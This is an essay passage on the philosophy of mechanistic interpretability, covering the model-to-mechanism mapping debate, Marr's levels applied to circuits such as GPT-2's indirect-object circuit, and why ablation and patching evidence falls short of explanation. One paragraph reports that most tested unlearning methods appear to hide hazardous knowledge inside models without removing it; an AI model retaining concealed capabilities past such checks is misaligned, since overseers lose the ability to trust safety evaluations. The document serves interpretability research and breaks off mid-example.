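Philosophers largely agree on what a mechanism is, but they disagree about whether an answer to just one of these questions can explain something by itself. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, finds this a little strange. The definition of a mechanism doesn't settle how closely a description has to follow the mechanism's parts before it explains anything.

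In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a strict standard called the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M, which Zednik quotes. It requires the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables to correspond to causal relations between the components. A model can omit parts of the mechanism and still satisfy 3M, as long as what it includes is accurate. The main argument for 3M is that without it nobody could distinguish a model that explains a behaviour from one that merely reproduces it.

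Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver extended this to functional analysis, in which psychologists explain an ability by breaking it down into simpler abilities without mentioning the brain. They concluded that functional analyses are mechanism sketches. On their view, the three-step recipe explains GPT-2's behaviour only as far as its steps correspond to something in the network. The steps correspond fairly well but not perfectly. The recipe discards a repeated name, whereas the S-Inhibition heads mostly pass on a word's position, and no step corresponds to the heads that make the right answer less likely.

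Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, replies that some models in psychology are not mechanistic but still meet the standards for a good explanation. One of his cases, which Zednik also discusses, is a model of how people recognise objects. It contains links that carry signals at infinite speed, so that units representing parts of the same object can fire together. No brain has such links, and Weiskopf doubts that the modellers meant to replace them with anything more realistic. Zednik answers that the links make it easier to understand what firing together contributes, but that this doesn't explain how people recognise objects. A model with impossible links is unlikely to predict details such as reaction times, and Zednik expects scientists to replace the links when they need those details. This seems right for a model that is supposed to show how something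 works, but it is less clear that every explanation has that purpose.

Frances Egan argues that scientists can explain an ability by identifying the mathematical function that a system computes, before they know anything about its parts. Marr's theory of early vision is her standard example. If we learn that a stage of vision blurs an image slightly and then picks out sharp changes in brightness, we can see why that stage would help an animal find the edges of objects. We understand the function independently of brains, and it would do the same job in a machine.

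Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a related argument about computations that turn up all over the nervous system. One of them is normalisation, in which a neuron's response depends on its own input relative to the input of its neighbours. A simple version is

response = own input ÷ (constant + total input to the group)

Suppose the constant is 20, the neuron's own input is 20 and the group's total is 80. The response is 0.20. If the scene becomes ten times brighter, the inputs rise to 200 and 800, but the response rises only to about 0.24. The neuron still signals how its input compares with the others' rather than how bright the scene is. Chirimuuta argues that this explains why neurons would behave this way, and that adding details about synapses wouldn't improve the explanation.

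Egan and Chirimuuta mostly answer "why" questions, and 3M is most convincing as a requirement on answers to "how" questions. If Kaplan and Craver restricted it to those answers, much of the disagreement would disappear. Some would remain, because Weiskopf thinks that even an account of how people do something can explain it without mapping onto parts.

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel take a middle position. They agree that mechanistic explanations describe real organisation but deny that more detail always makes them better. One of their examples is a pattern of connections found in many gene networks. Gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z comes on only when X and Y are both active. Since Y's product takes time to build up, a short burst of X ends before Z can start, so Z responds only to a lasting signal. This is clear from the pattern alone, without knowing which genes are involved or what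 they are made of. The explanation is abstract but still describes parts and connections, and it would be false of a cell that lacked them. This is probably the most useful position for people who study circuits, because their diagrams also leave out most of what happens inside each component.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins revised the mapping requirement. Their version, 3M++, has two parts. First, a model must be a runnable abstraction, meaning that it can omit detail but must take the same kind of input as the real system and broadly predict its behaviour. Second, the model's internal parts must map onto the brain by the same principles scientists use to map one individual's brain onto another's. Requiring a neuron-for-neuron match would be unreasonable, because no two people's brains match that closely. Suzuki and Sugawara applied both requirements to language models as explanations of human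 language and concluded that current models don't meet them.

When the thing to be explained is a network rather than a brain, the nearest equivalent to another individual would be a copy of the network trained from different random starting weights. A 3M++ explanation of GPT-2 would then be a simplified, runnable program whose internal steps match GPT-2's about as well as such a copy's do.

### Applying the idea to AI

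Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. They contrast this with most work on explainable AI, which supplies separate tools for separate purposes, such as a tool that highlights the parts of an input that most affected a decision. Their best example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted this, and highlighting the label wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to understand and to predict in new cases.

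The discovery about CLIP concerned one group of neurons and was useful without any account of the rest. It therefore supports a narrower claim than Kästner and Crook's. They hope for holistic explanations, which cover the functional organisation of a whole system, and think that safety requires them.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) describes a research strategy in which researchers break an ability down into simpler operations, find the part that performs each one, and then, if they can, put the parts back together in a working model. The work on curve detectors in InceptionV1 followed this pattern, ending with researchers rebuilding the detectors from their own account. Rabiza also applies Machamer and colleagues' definition to image classifiers. The process starts with an image and a set of learned weights. Filters slide over the image to detect patterns,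 later operations remove negative values and merge neighbouring results, and the process ends with a probability for each category. At one point Rabiza lists error minimisation among the activities of a network's components, but that belongs to the learning mechanism, which no longer operates when someone uses the trained network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a definition of the field. They count work as mechanistic interpretability if it produces explanations with four properties:

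- **Model-level:** they explain the network itself, as opposed to the larger product that contains it.
- **Ontic:** they refer to things that really exist in the network.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** they trace the steps that lead from cause to effect.
- **Falsifiable:** tests could show that they are wrong.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen insist that explaining is something people do with diagrams and descriptions, and that a mechanism doesn't explain anything just by existing. Their view is compatible with the "ontic" condition as long as the condition only requires the descriptions to be about real parts.

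Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set a higher standard for accuracy than most circuit studies. Researchers often call an explanation faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. A short program that follows the three-step recipe would pass that test on nearly all the indirect-object sentences. Explanatory faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the model's activations closely at each layer. The short program has no intermediate values to compare with most of those layers, and the 26-head circuit has none for the MLP layers.

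This standard assumes that there is something definite for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this assumption, holding that a network's learned structure contains an ideal explanation of its behaviour, and they argue that this explanation is unique. They also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new data, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this conjecture is true. That is a reason to hope the conjecture is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

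### The case against one true decomposition

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that each network has a single correct division into parts. They find this assumption in phrases such as "the true, disentangled features", and they think it affects how researchers interpret results. For example, when a sparse autoencoder has room for more features, it often splits one feature into several narrower ones. Many researchers treat this splitting as a sign that the method hasn't yet found the real features, but Williams and colleagues argue that it is a problem only if there is exactly one correct division.

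Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Their argument draws on nested levels. A biologist can study an animal, an organ, a cell or a molecule. Each level has its own parts and activities, and none is more real than the others. Which level matters most depends on what the researcher wants to do. Similarly, someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need different parts from someone who wants to detect deception.

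The biological comparison works well for some cases of feature splitting. If a feature for Korean text splits into one for news and one for conversation, the broad feature and the narrow ones can both be real, just as an organ and its cells are. The comparison works less well if two decompositions divide the network differently at the same level of detail, so that neither one's features are parts of the other's. Biologists don't usually find two conflicting ways to divide an animal into organs. Accepting both decompositions would require the stronger view that the division into parts depends on the researcher's purposes, which Williams and colleagues lean towards.

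Even so, some decompositions would be better than others. Researchers who propose a set of parts can predict what will happen when they change one of them, and the prediction may fail. Williams and colleagues add that some of this evidence can come from outside the network. Unusual errors and patterns of breakdown can also favour one account of the parts over another, as when GPT-2 small began to choose the wrong name after a second mention of "Mary".

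## Which of Marr's levels a circuit description belongs to

Researchers who agree on how to divide a network into parts can still disagree about which of Marr's levels their description belongs to. The indirect-object circuit might be the algorithm that GPT-2 small runs, or it might only be the implementation of that algorithm. Psychologists had a similar argument in the 1980s about connectionist models, which were much smaller neural networks.

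### Broadbent's objection

David Rumelhart and James McClelland proposed that human memory is distributed, with each memory spread over many connections that also store other memories. The psychologist Donald Broadbent conceded that this was probably true, but he thought it was a point about physiology. In his view, psychologists should work at the computational level, and their evidence had no bearing on how the brain implements memory. In *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985), Rumelhart and McClelland replied that he had left out the algorithmic level, the middle of Marr's levels. Their model belonged there because it described how a system represents, stores and retrieves information.

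One rival was John Morton's logogen model, in which each word has its own detector, called a logogen. Broadbent argued that a system with separate storage could compute anything that a distributed system could. Rumelhart and McClelland thought this kind of equivalence was too weak to matter. Two sorting methods can give the same result, but one may slow down far more than the other as the list gets longer. Psychologists measure how long people take, which problems they find hard and how they cope with noise. All of these depend on the algorithm, so these measurements can favour one model over the other.

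Some colleagues raised a different objection, comparing the logogen model to a program in Pascal, a high-level language, and the distributed model to the low-level assembly code that a compiler makes from it. They asked why anyone would write assembly code when Pascal is so much shorter. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that the two match exactly only because a compiler produced one from the other. A program written directly in assembly code may have no exact Pascal equivalent. Olah later made the same point by remarking that trained networks never had any source code.

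Rumelhart and McClelland preferred a comparison with physics that Paul Smolensky had suggested. Newtonian mechanics makes the same predictions as quantum theory in most everyday cases, but it is an approximation, and physicists know where it fails. Logogens, or word detectors, might be approximations too. A theorist who uses them has to decide whether a word has one detector or three, whereas a distributed model can have the equivalent of half a detector. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that the algorithmic level may contain several sublevels, some coarser than others.

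### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, gave a more ambitious argument that networks are at best implementations. They counted a level as cognitive if the system's states at that level represent something in the world. Connectionist models usually met this condition. In one model of the Necker cube, for example, each unit stands for a visual feature of one of the two ways of seeing the drawing. So the dispute was about what structure the representations have:

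1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The only available explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, as the two sentences do.
3. Nothing about networks as such guarantees this. A network could have a unit for "John loves the girl" and no way to represent "the girl loves John".
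4. So the mind is not a network at the cognitive level. Connectionists have either the wrong theory of thought or a theory of how the brain implements a system of structured symbols.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared speaking a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book can learn one sentence and have no idea how to say a closely related one, but this never happens to native speakers. They thought the same was true of animals, and that it would be strange to find one that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but could never learn to choose a picture of a triangle larger than a square. They admitted that this was an empirical claim.

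They used an ordinary computer to show how a network could be mere implementation. The VAX, a popular machine at the time, was physically a network of switches that passed signals to each other. But like any conventional computer, it handled its representations by running programs that operated on symbols, so people could learn little from its physical structure about how it processed information.

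Smolensky rejected the claim that connectionist representations lack parts, and thought Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked what distributed representations can do. *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* describes the tensor product, a way to build structured representations. Each item and each role it can play has its own pattern of activity. To put an item in a role, one multiplies every number in the item's pattern by every number in the role's pattern. Adding up the results for all the items gives the representation of the whole thought.

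Suppose John's pattern is (2, 1) and the girl's is (1, 3), while the pattern for the one who loves is (1, 1) and for the one who is loved is (1, −1). Four units can then represent "John loves the girl":

John as the one who loves: 2, 2, 1, 1
The girl as the one who is loved: 1, −1, 3, −3
Sum: 3, 1, 4, −2

No single unit stands for John. But the average of the first two numbers is 2 and the average of the last two is 1, which is John's pattern, so later units can compute who does the loving. "The girl loves John" comes out as 3, −1, 4, 2, and the same averages give (1, 3), the girl's pattern. This network can represent both thoughts with the same parts.

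The example shows that a network can have structured representations, but not that every network must. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why systematic thought isn't an accident. They had already said that a network can implement a symbol system, and they could describe the tensor product as a way of doing that. Smolensky didn't want connectionists to settle for implementing the symbolic theory. He thought that the parts change with context, so that "coffee" has one representation in "can with coffee" and another in "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that this would undermine simple reasoning. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this inference works only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

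Researchers can investigate whether a trained network's representations have this structure. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that intermediate symbolic representations have emerged inside language models, although neither the architecture nor the training explicitly encourages them. So we can't tell whether a system works with symbols just from the fact that it is a network. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's own criterion, a circuit made of features is already at a cognitive level, because features track properties of the world.

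### Where current writers put circuits

People who apply Marr's levels to modern AI still disagree about where circuits belong. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts them at the implementational level, while *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) puts them at the algorithmic level. Keller and Eisenmann describe the hardware as the substrate. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies the levels to a system that is still learning.

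| Classification | Computational | Algorithmic | Implementational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ku and colleagues | Predicting the next token, and the ideal way to do it | Representations and processes inferred from behaviour | Neurons and circuits, studied with activation patching and sparse autoencoders |
| Davies and Khakzar | The desired transformation of inputs into outputs | Features and circuits | The physical or software medium |
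| Keller and Eisenmann | The training objective | The transformer's matrix multiplications | Computer hardware |
| Hamrick and Mohamed, on an agent that plays Atari games | Choosing actions that earn the most reward | Q-learning, a procedure for learning which actions pay off | The network and the rest of the training software |

Ku and colleagues match each level to a discipline, with methods from cognitive psychology at the algorithmic level and methods from neuroscience at the implementational level. This sorts findings by where the evidence came from. For example, GPT-3's ratings of how similar musical notes are fit a helix, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. Ku and colleagues count this as an algorithmic finding. They count the discovery of circular patterns in models' activations, which represent things that come in cycles, as implementational. Yet both findings are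 about the shape of a representation, and differ in whether researchers questioned the model or examined its activations. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between the two levels.

Davies and Khakzar divide mechanistic interpretability into semantic interpretation, which studies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which studies what operations it performs on those representations and includes the study of circuits. They argue that without such work, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially. The representations would just be lists of numbers, and the algorithm would be the entire calculation from input to output. This is a problem for Keller and Eisenmann's description of matrix multiplication as the algorithm, because every transformer multiplies matrices, including those that can't identify an indirect object. Keller and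 Eisenmann seem to use the terms differently later, when they say that methods such as circuit tracing explain models at the implementational and algorithmic levels.

The classification also depends on which system one analyses. After analysing the whole Atari agent, Hamrick and Mohamed analyse its vision network separately. The network's goal is now to turn an image into a compact description that doesn't change when objects move around the screen. Its algorithm is convolution, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, and its implementation is the chips that do the arithmetic. So the network's design is implementational in the analysis of the whole agent and algorithmic in the analysis of the network alone. Hamrick and Mohamed see this flexibility as an advantage.

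They also show why it helps to be clear about levels. Suppose a critic complains that the agent doesn't really know what a ball or a paddle is. This could mean that its goal is wrong, because it earns reward for points and not for recognising objects, in which case it needs a new objective. Or it could mean that its network is badly suited to representing objects, in which case it needs a new network. Davies and Khakzar reply that such an analysis of training doesn't tell us what the trained network represents or does. That is true, but it isn't a reason to reject the analysis, because one can ask Marr's questions about the learning process and then about what it produces, as Nishihara suggested to Poggio.

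The meaning of "implementation" remains unsettled. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a way to assess whether AI systems are conscious, splits Marr's implementation level into three: a system's internal causal structure, its functions as an organism, and its connection with its environment.

### Recalling a fact, from the task to the layer

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) adds a level between algorithm and implementation for primitives, the basic operations and representations that a network can use as building blocks. Training may produce these primitives, so they differ from the neurons and layers that engineers design. Marr's 1976 list included a similar level, where an algorithm becomes committed to particular mechanisms, but he later dropped it. The paper illustrates all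 four levels with factual recall, as when a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

Vilas and colleagues first define the task, which is recalling facts. A fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris), and a domain is a set of facts. The input is a triple with its attribute missing, and the output must be a completed triple in the domain. If a country has several official languages, any of them counts as correct. To explain why a model would perform this task, they suggest that people expect truthful answers from a chatbot. This is the weakest part of their example, since recalling facts would also help a model that only had to predict ordinary text.

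At the algorithmic level, they adapt a proposal by Chughtai and colleagues. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, raises the scores of words associated with the subject, the relation, or the two together, combines the results and outputs the word with the highest score. Here is how this could work with made-up scores, if combining them means adding:

| Source of the score | Paris | French | Rome |
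|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "Capital" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 2 |

"France" alone isn't enough to choose between "Paris" and "French", and "capital" alone isn't enough to choose between "Paris" and "Rome", but the sum of their contributions favours "Paris". A different algorithm could do the same task, for instance by looking up each complete pair of subject and relation in a table.

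The algorithm doesn't specify how the model raises a score. For this, Vilas and colleagues propose a primitive called a key-value memory. Each key is a list of numbers that detects a pattern in the input, and each has a matching value, which is the information to add when the key finds its pattern. In symbols,

output = f(k₁ · x) v₁ + f(k₂ · x) v₂ + …

where x is the input, k · x measures how well a key matches it, and f turns the match into a strength. If one key responds to "France", its value might raise the scores of "Paris" and "French".

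Finally, a description at the implementational level identifies the parts of the network that do this. An MLP layer has a suitable form, because the vectors in its first weight matrix can be the keys and the corresponding vectors in its second can be the values. Attention layers can also act as key-value memories, so you can't tell from the primitive alone which layer to look in.

Separating the levels makes the explanation easier to test. If MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve the subject's attributes, some of their keys should respond strongly to the subject's name, and the matching values should promote words related to it. The prediction should also fail for an untrained model. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to ask how likely their method would be to reveal a mechanism's absence.

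The extra level is useful for operations that occur in many tasks. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Vilas and colleagues classify research on induction heads as a search for primitives, while Ku and colleagues use the heads as their example of a circuit at the implementational level. The two groups also differ on Chughtai and colleagues' account of factual recall. Vilas and colleagues use it as an algorithm, while Ku and colleagues discuss it under implementation, even though they call it an example of a "multi-part" algorithm.

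### What could change while the description stayed true

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) suggest that researchers state which level each study addresses. They give three sample claims about grammar. The computational claim is "This model is capable of completing grammatically correct sentences." The algorithmic claim is that the model finds the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, and chooses the verb to match. The implementational claim is that a certain set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

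When the level of a circuit description is unclear, one way to find it is to ask what could change in the network while the description stayed true. Different parts can carry out the same steps, and different steps can produce the same answers. A description is implementational if it becomes false when the same steps move to other parts. It is algorithmic if it stays true after that change but becomes false when the network reaches the same answers by other steps. If it stays true after both changes, it describes what the network computes.

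The indirect-object circuit provides a statement of each kind. Head 9.9 is one of GPT-2 small's three Name Movers. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.)

| Statement | It would stay true if | It would become false if | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 9.9 copies "Mary" to the output | The model ran on a different chip | Another head did the copying instead | Implementational |
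| The model marks the position of the repeated name and copies a name from elsewhere | Other heads carried out these steps | The model got the same answers without using positions | Algorithmic |
| The model outputs the name that occurs only once | The model used any other steps that gave the same answers | The model output the repeated name | Computational |

The change in the first row is easy to make because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order makes no difference. If an engineer swapped the weights of head 9.9 with those of another head in the same layer, the model would give the same output for every input. The statement about head 9.9 would then be false, but "some head copies the name it attends to" would still be true. So a sentence about a named head can combine an implementational claim about where something happens with an algorithmic claim about what happens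 there.

The middle statement comes from experiments on the S-Inhibition heads, which showed that the position of the repeated name matters more than its identity. A model that relied only on identity could answer correctly just as often, so correct answers alone couldn't have established this. Researchers had to examine the model's internals, but that doesn't make the statement one about implementation.

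The rule in the last row gives only part of a computational theory, because it doesn't explain why the unrepeated name is the right one. That name is right because English writers would normally put "himself" if John gave a drink to John, so the sentence is unlikely to end with a second "John". The rule also describes GPT-2 small only approximately, since the model sometimes chooses the wrong name.

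The three-step recipe for the task is a computational-level description if it is meant only to summarise the model's answers, and an algorithmic-level description if it is meant to describe the steps the model goes through. Evidence that the model reaches the same answers by different steps would refute only the algorithmic description.

The test also explains much of the disagreement over where circuits belong. Wang and colleagues' study contains all three kinds of statement, and Vilas and colleagues accordingly list it as both algorithmic and implementational. Naming a level for each study, as He and colleagues ask researchers to do, is therefore too coarse, and it would be better to name one for each claim. Activation patching and sparse autoencoders are methods that can support different kinds of claim, so they don't belong to a level. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature for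 Korean text in a layer of 512 neurons. Reordering the neurons, and adjusting the connections to match, would change the list of numbers that gives the feature's direction. The model's outputs would stay the same, and it would still have a variable that tracks Korean text.

The test also supports Rumelhart and McClelland against Broadbent. Their claim that memories share connections would be false of a system with a separate detector for each word, even if that system gave the same answers. But the claim could still be true if the brain used different neurons, or if someone ran the model on a computer.

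"Parts" can mean attention heads or chips. The statement about head 9.9 would still be true if GPT-2 small were moved to a laptop, so it is algorithmic if the medium is the hardware, but implementational if the medium is the network. Researchers therefore have to say which medium they mean. Most people who study circuits mean the network, since they want to explain what training put into the weights, not how a chip multiplies numbers.

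Steps can also be more or less specific. "Copy the name that isn't repeated" and "use its rival's position to avoid copying the wrong name" both describe steps, but more kinds of network would satisfy the first. This fits Rumelhart and McClelland's suggestion that the algorithmic level has sublevels. The test can show that one statement is more general than another even when the boundary between levels is unclear.

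## Why finding the parts may not explain the behaviour

"Head 9.9 copies 'Mary' to the output" is a claim about what a part of GPT-2 small does. Much of the evidence about circuits supports a weaker claim, that the output changes when someone interferes with a part. Localisation means finding the parts that a behaviour depends on without yet knowing what they do. A short argument concludes that this isn't enough for an explanation:

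1. Interventions such as ablation and patching show which parts a behaviour depends on.
2. The fact that a behaviour depends on a part doesn't settle what the part does.
3. An explanation of an ability has to describe the operations that the parts perform and how those operations fit together.
4. So a circuit that rests only on such interventions isn't yet an explanation.

The third step follows from the definition of a mechanism as parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. It holds for explanations of how a system does something, but not for every kind of question. If a damaged model starts choosing the wrong name, people may only want to know that it lost its Name Movers, but that doesn't explain how an undamaged model chooses the right name. The other two premises are about what experiments can show, and researchers have evidence on both.

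### Lesions in a computer chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tests the methods of neuroscience on a system that people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulation based on this work gives the voltage on every wire at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes per second, which is better data than anyone has about a brain.

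Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped one or two of the games when removed, and a few of them stopped only Donkey Kong.

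The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed belong to adders and other general-purpose circuits, which the three games happen to use differently. In a brain, someone might mistake such parts for a Donkey Kong area. Jonas and Kording thought the results revealed little about what each transistor does and were unlikely to apply to a fourth game. Recording the transistors' activity was no more reliable than removing them. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their function was not directly related to brightness.

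This is good evidence for the second premise, because the dependence was real and its natural interpretation was wrong. The comparison with neural networks is imperfect, though. Each game's program is on its cartridge, so no transistor could have been specific to Donkey Kong, whereas a network's weights hold everything it learned and could include a part that serves a single task. Removing a transistor is also a crude experiment, and someone who instead set an adder's inputs by hand and watched its outputs could work out that it adds.

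### Facts that researchers could edit in the wrong place

In a similar case from 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's name until the model could no longer answer, then restored the original activations at one layer and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Restoring MLP layers in the middle of the model had the largest effect. The team then developed a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one such layer. The method worked well, so tracing seemed to have shown them where to edit.

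Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference in 2023 with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect and tried editing the fact at different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the largest effects, but they found almost no relationship. Some layers were better places to edit than others, but once the layer was known, knowing the tracing effect barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. They also tried several versions of the editing task that were closer to what tracing measures. In the most favourable one, tracing accounted for only about 3% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

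These results are compatible with causal tracing being accurate. Tracing identifies where information passes during one run of the model, while editing tests where a change to the weights would alter the answer. Information may pass through several layers, and a change at any of them, or earlier, could alter the answer. Both methods provide evidence about cause and effect, but the results of one can't be inferred from the other, and even together they don't show that a fact is stored in a particular place.

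More recent work suggests that there may be no single place where a fact is stored. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a model usually keeps giving the right answer until someone has changed many neurons. Most of those neurons represent things related to the fact, so people can still interpret them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, examines "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and finds that most of those tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A change in the answer is therefore poor evidence that an editor has found the fact itself.

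### When the rest of the network responds

The first premise also needs some correction, because spare parts like GPT-2 small's Backup heads, which can hide the importance of the Name Movers, are common. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss, which they called the hydra effect. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would be an obvious explanation for the spares.

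Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied the effect for individual attention heads in 2024. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a great deal between prompts, and sometimes overshot. Part of it came from the model rescaling its residual stream to a standard size just before the output. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. This alone could make up for as much as 30% of the head's direct effect, although no other part had taken over its function.

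The opposite error also occurs, when an intervention makes a part look more essential than it is. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. The bird's song falls apart at once if researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region, but it recovers after a while if they destroy the region permanently. The sudden silencing exaggerated the region's importance because it disrupted other circuits further along. Hu and colleagues conclude that the result of an intervention reflects both the part and how everything else responds to its loss.

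A more accurate first premise is that interventions show what a behaviour depends on when the rest of the system responds, or fails to respond, in a particular way. Researchers can control some of these responses with path patching or by removing parts in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 144 heads there are 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

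In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for the likelihood that some would come out positive by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did the equivalent with BERT, an older language model. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. These correlations disappear after correcting for the number of comparisons. But a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations, also did better than chance, and that result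 is harder to dismiss.

A network with random weights still passes on information about its input. "Excellent" and "awful" enter as different numbers, so they generally produce different activations whatever the weights are. A probe can learn to tell them apart even though the network has never learned which reviews are favourable. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, since researchers have used them to extract features that look meaningful from untrained transformers.

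Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If a trained network scores higher than all 20 randomised ones, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, just under 5%. When they applied such a test to probing, some discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller. They call this a low bar, because a trained network can pass it and still fit several incompatible explanations.

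Most of this evidence concerns methods that read information out of a network, so it bears less directly on interventions. Still, some parts of an untrained network will affect its outputs more than others. Anyone could rank its attention heads by importance and draw a diagram of the top 26. But an untrained GPT-2 wouldn't choose the right name 99.3% of the time, as the trained model does. A circuit is meant to explain an ability, and a list of influential parts doesn't show that the network has one.

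### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Each of these cases involves a step from one kind of claim to a stronger one. Hu and colleagues distinguish claims about what information is present in a network, what information the network uses, what role a part plays, and how several roles are organised. The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small has an example of each.

| Claim | In the indirect-object task | Experiment that would support it |
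|---|---|---|
| Information is present | The activations contain the position of the repeated name | Train a probe to read the position |
| The network uses it | The answer depends on that position | Change the position signal and see whether the answer changes |
| A part has a causal role | The S-Inhibition heads pass on the position, which turns the Name Movers away from it | Reverse the position signal but not the identity signal, and check the result against what the proposed role predicts |
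| The roles are organised | Duplicate Token heads supply the S-Inhibition heads, which act on the Name Movers | Change the signal along one route and measure the next part in the chain |

Evidence for one row often gets mistaken for evidence for the next. In human vision, for instance, researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people will categorise it.

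Organisation is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing several interventions. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, neurons on both sides of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. Each side might have produced this activity alone, both might have kept copies, or each might have needed the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the delay ended. So either side could keep the plan going and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown by itself.

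The mouse experiment also shows the limits of the argument from localisation. The argument's second premise is true of a single removal, but not of a set of interventions researchers choose because rival accounts of a part predict different results. Wang and colleagues used such interventions when they made the position and identity signals conflict, so their account of the S-Inhibition heads is more than localisation, though their result about the later MLP layers is not.

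### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, contains some of the best examples of circuits with definite operations. The researchers replaced the MLP layers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a trained substitute containing 30 million features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, they also fixed where the attention heads attended. This let them calculate how much each feature directly contributed to each later one, which they showed in a diagram called an attribution graph. Since the substitute might work differently from the real model, they tested the graph by changing features in the original.

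In one case, the model had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that produces one token at a time could instead have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

If those features hold a planned ending, changing them at the line break should change the line's ending and the words that lead up to it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. Someone who knew only that the activations at the line break matter would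 have had no reason to predict these particular results.

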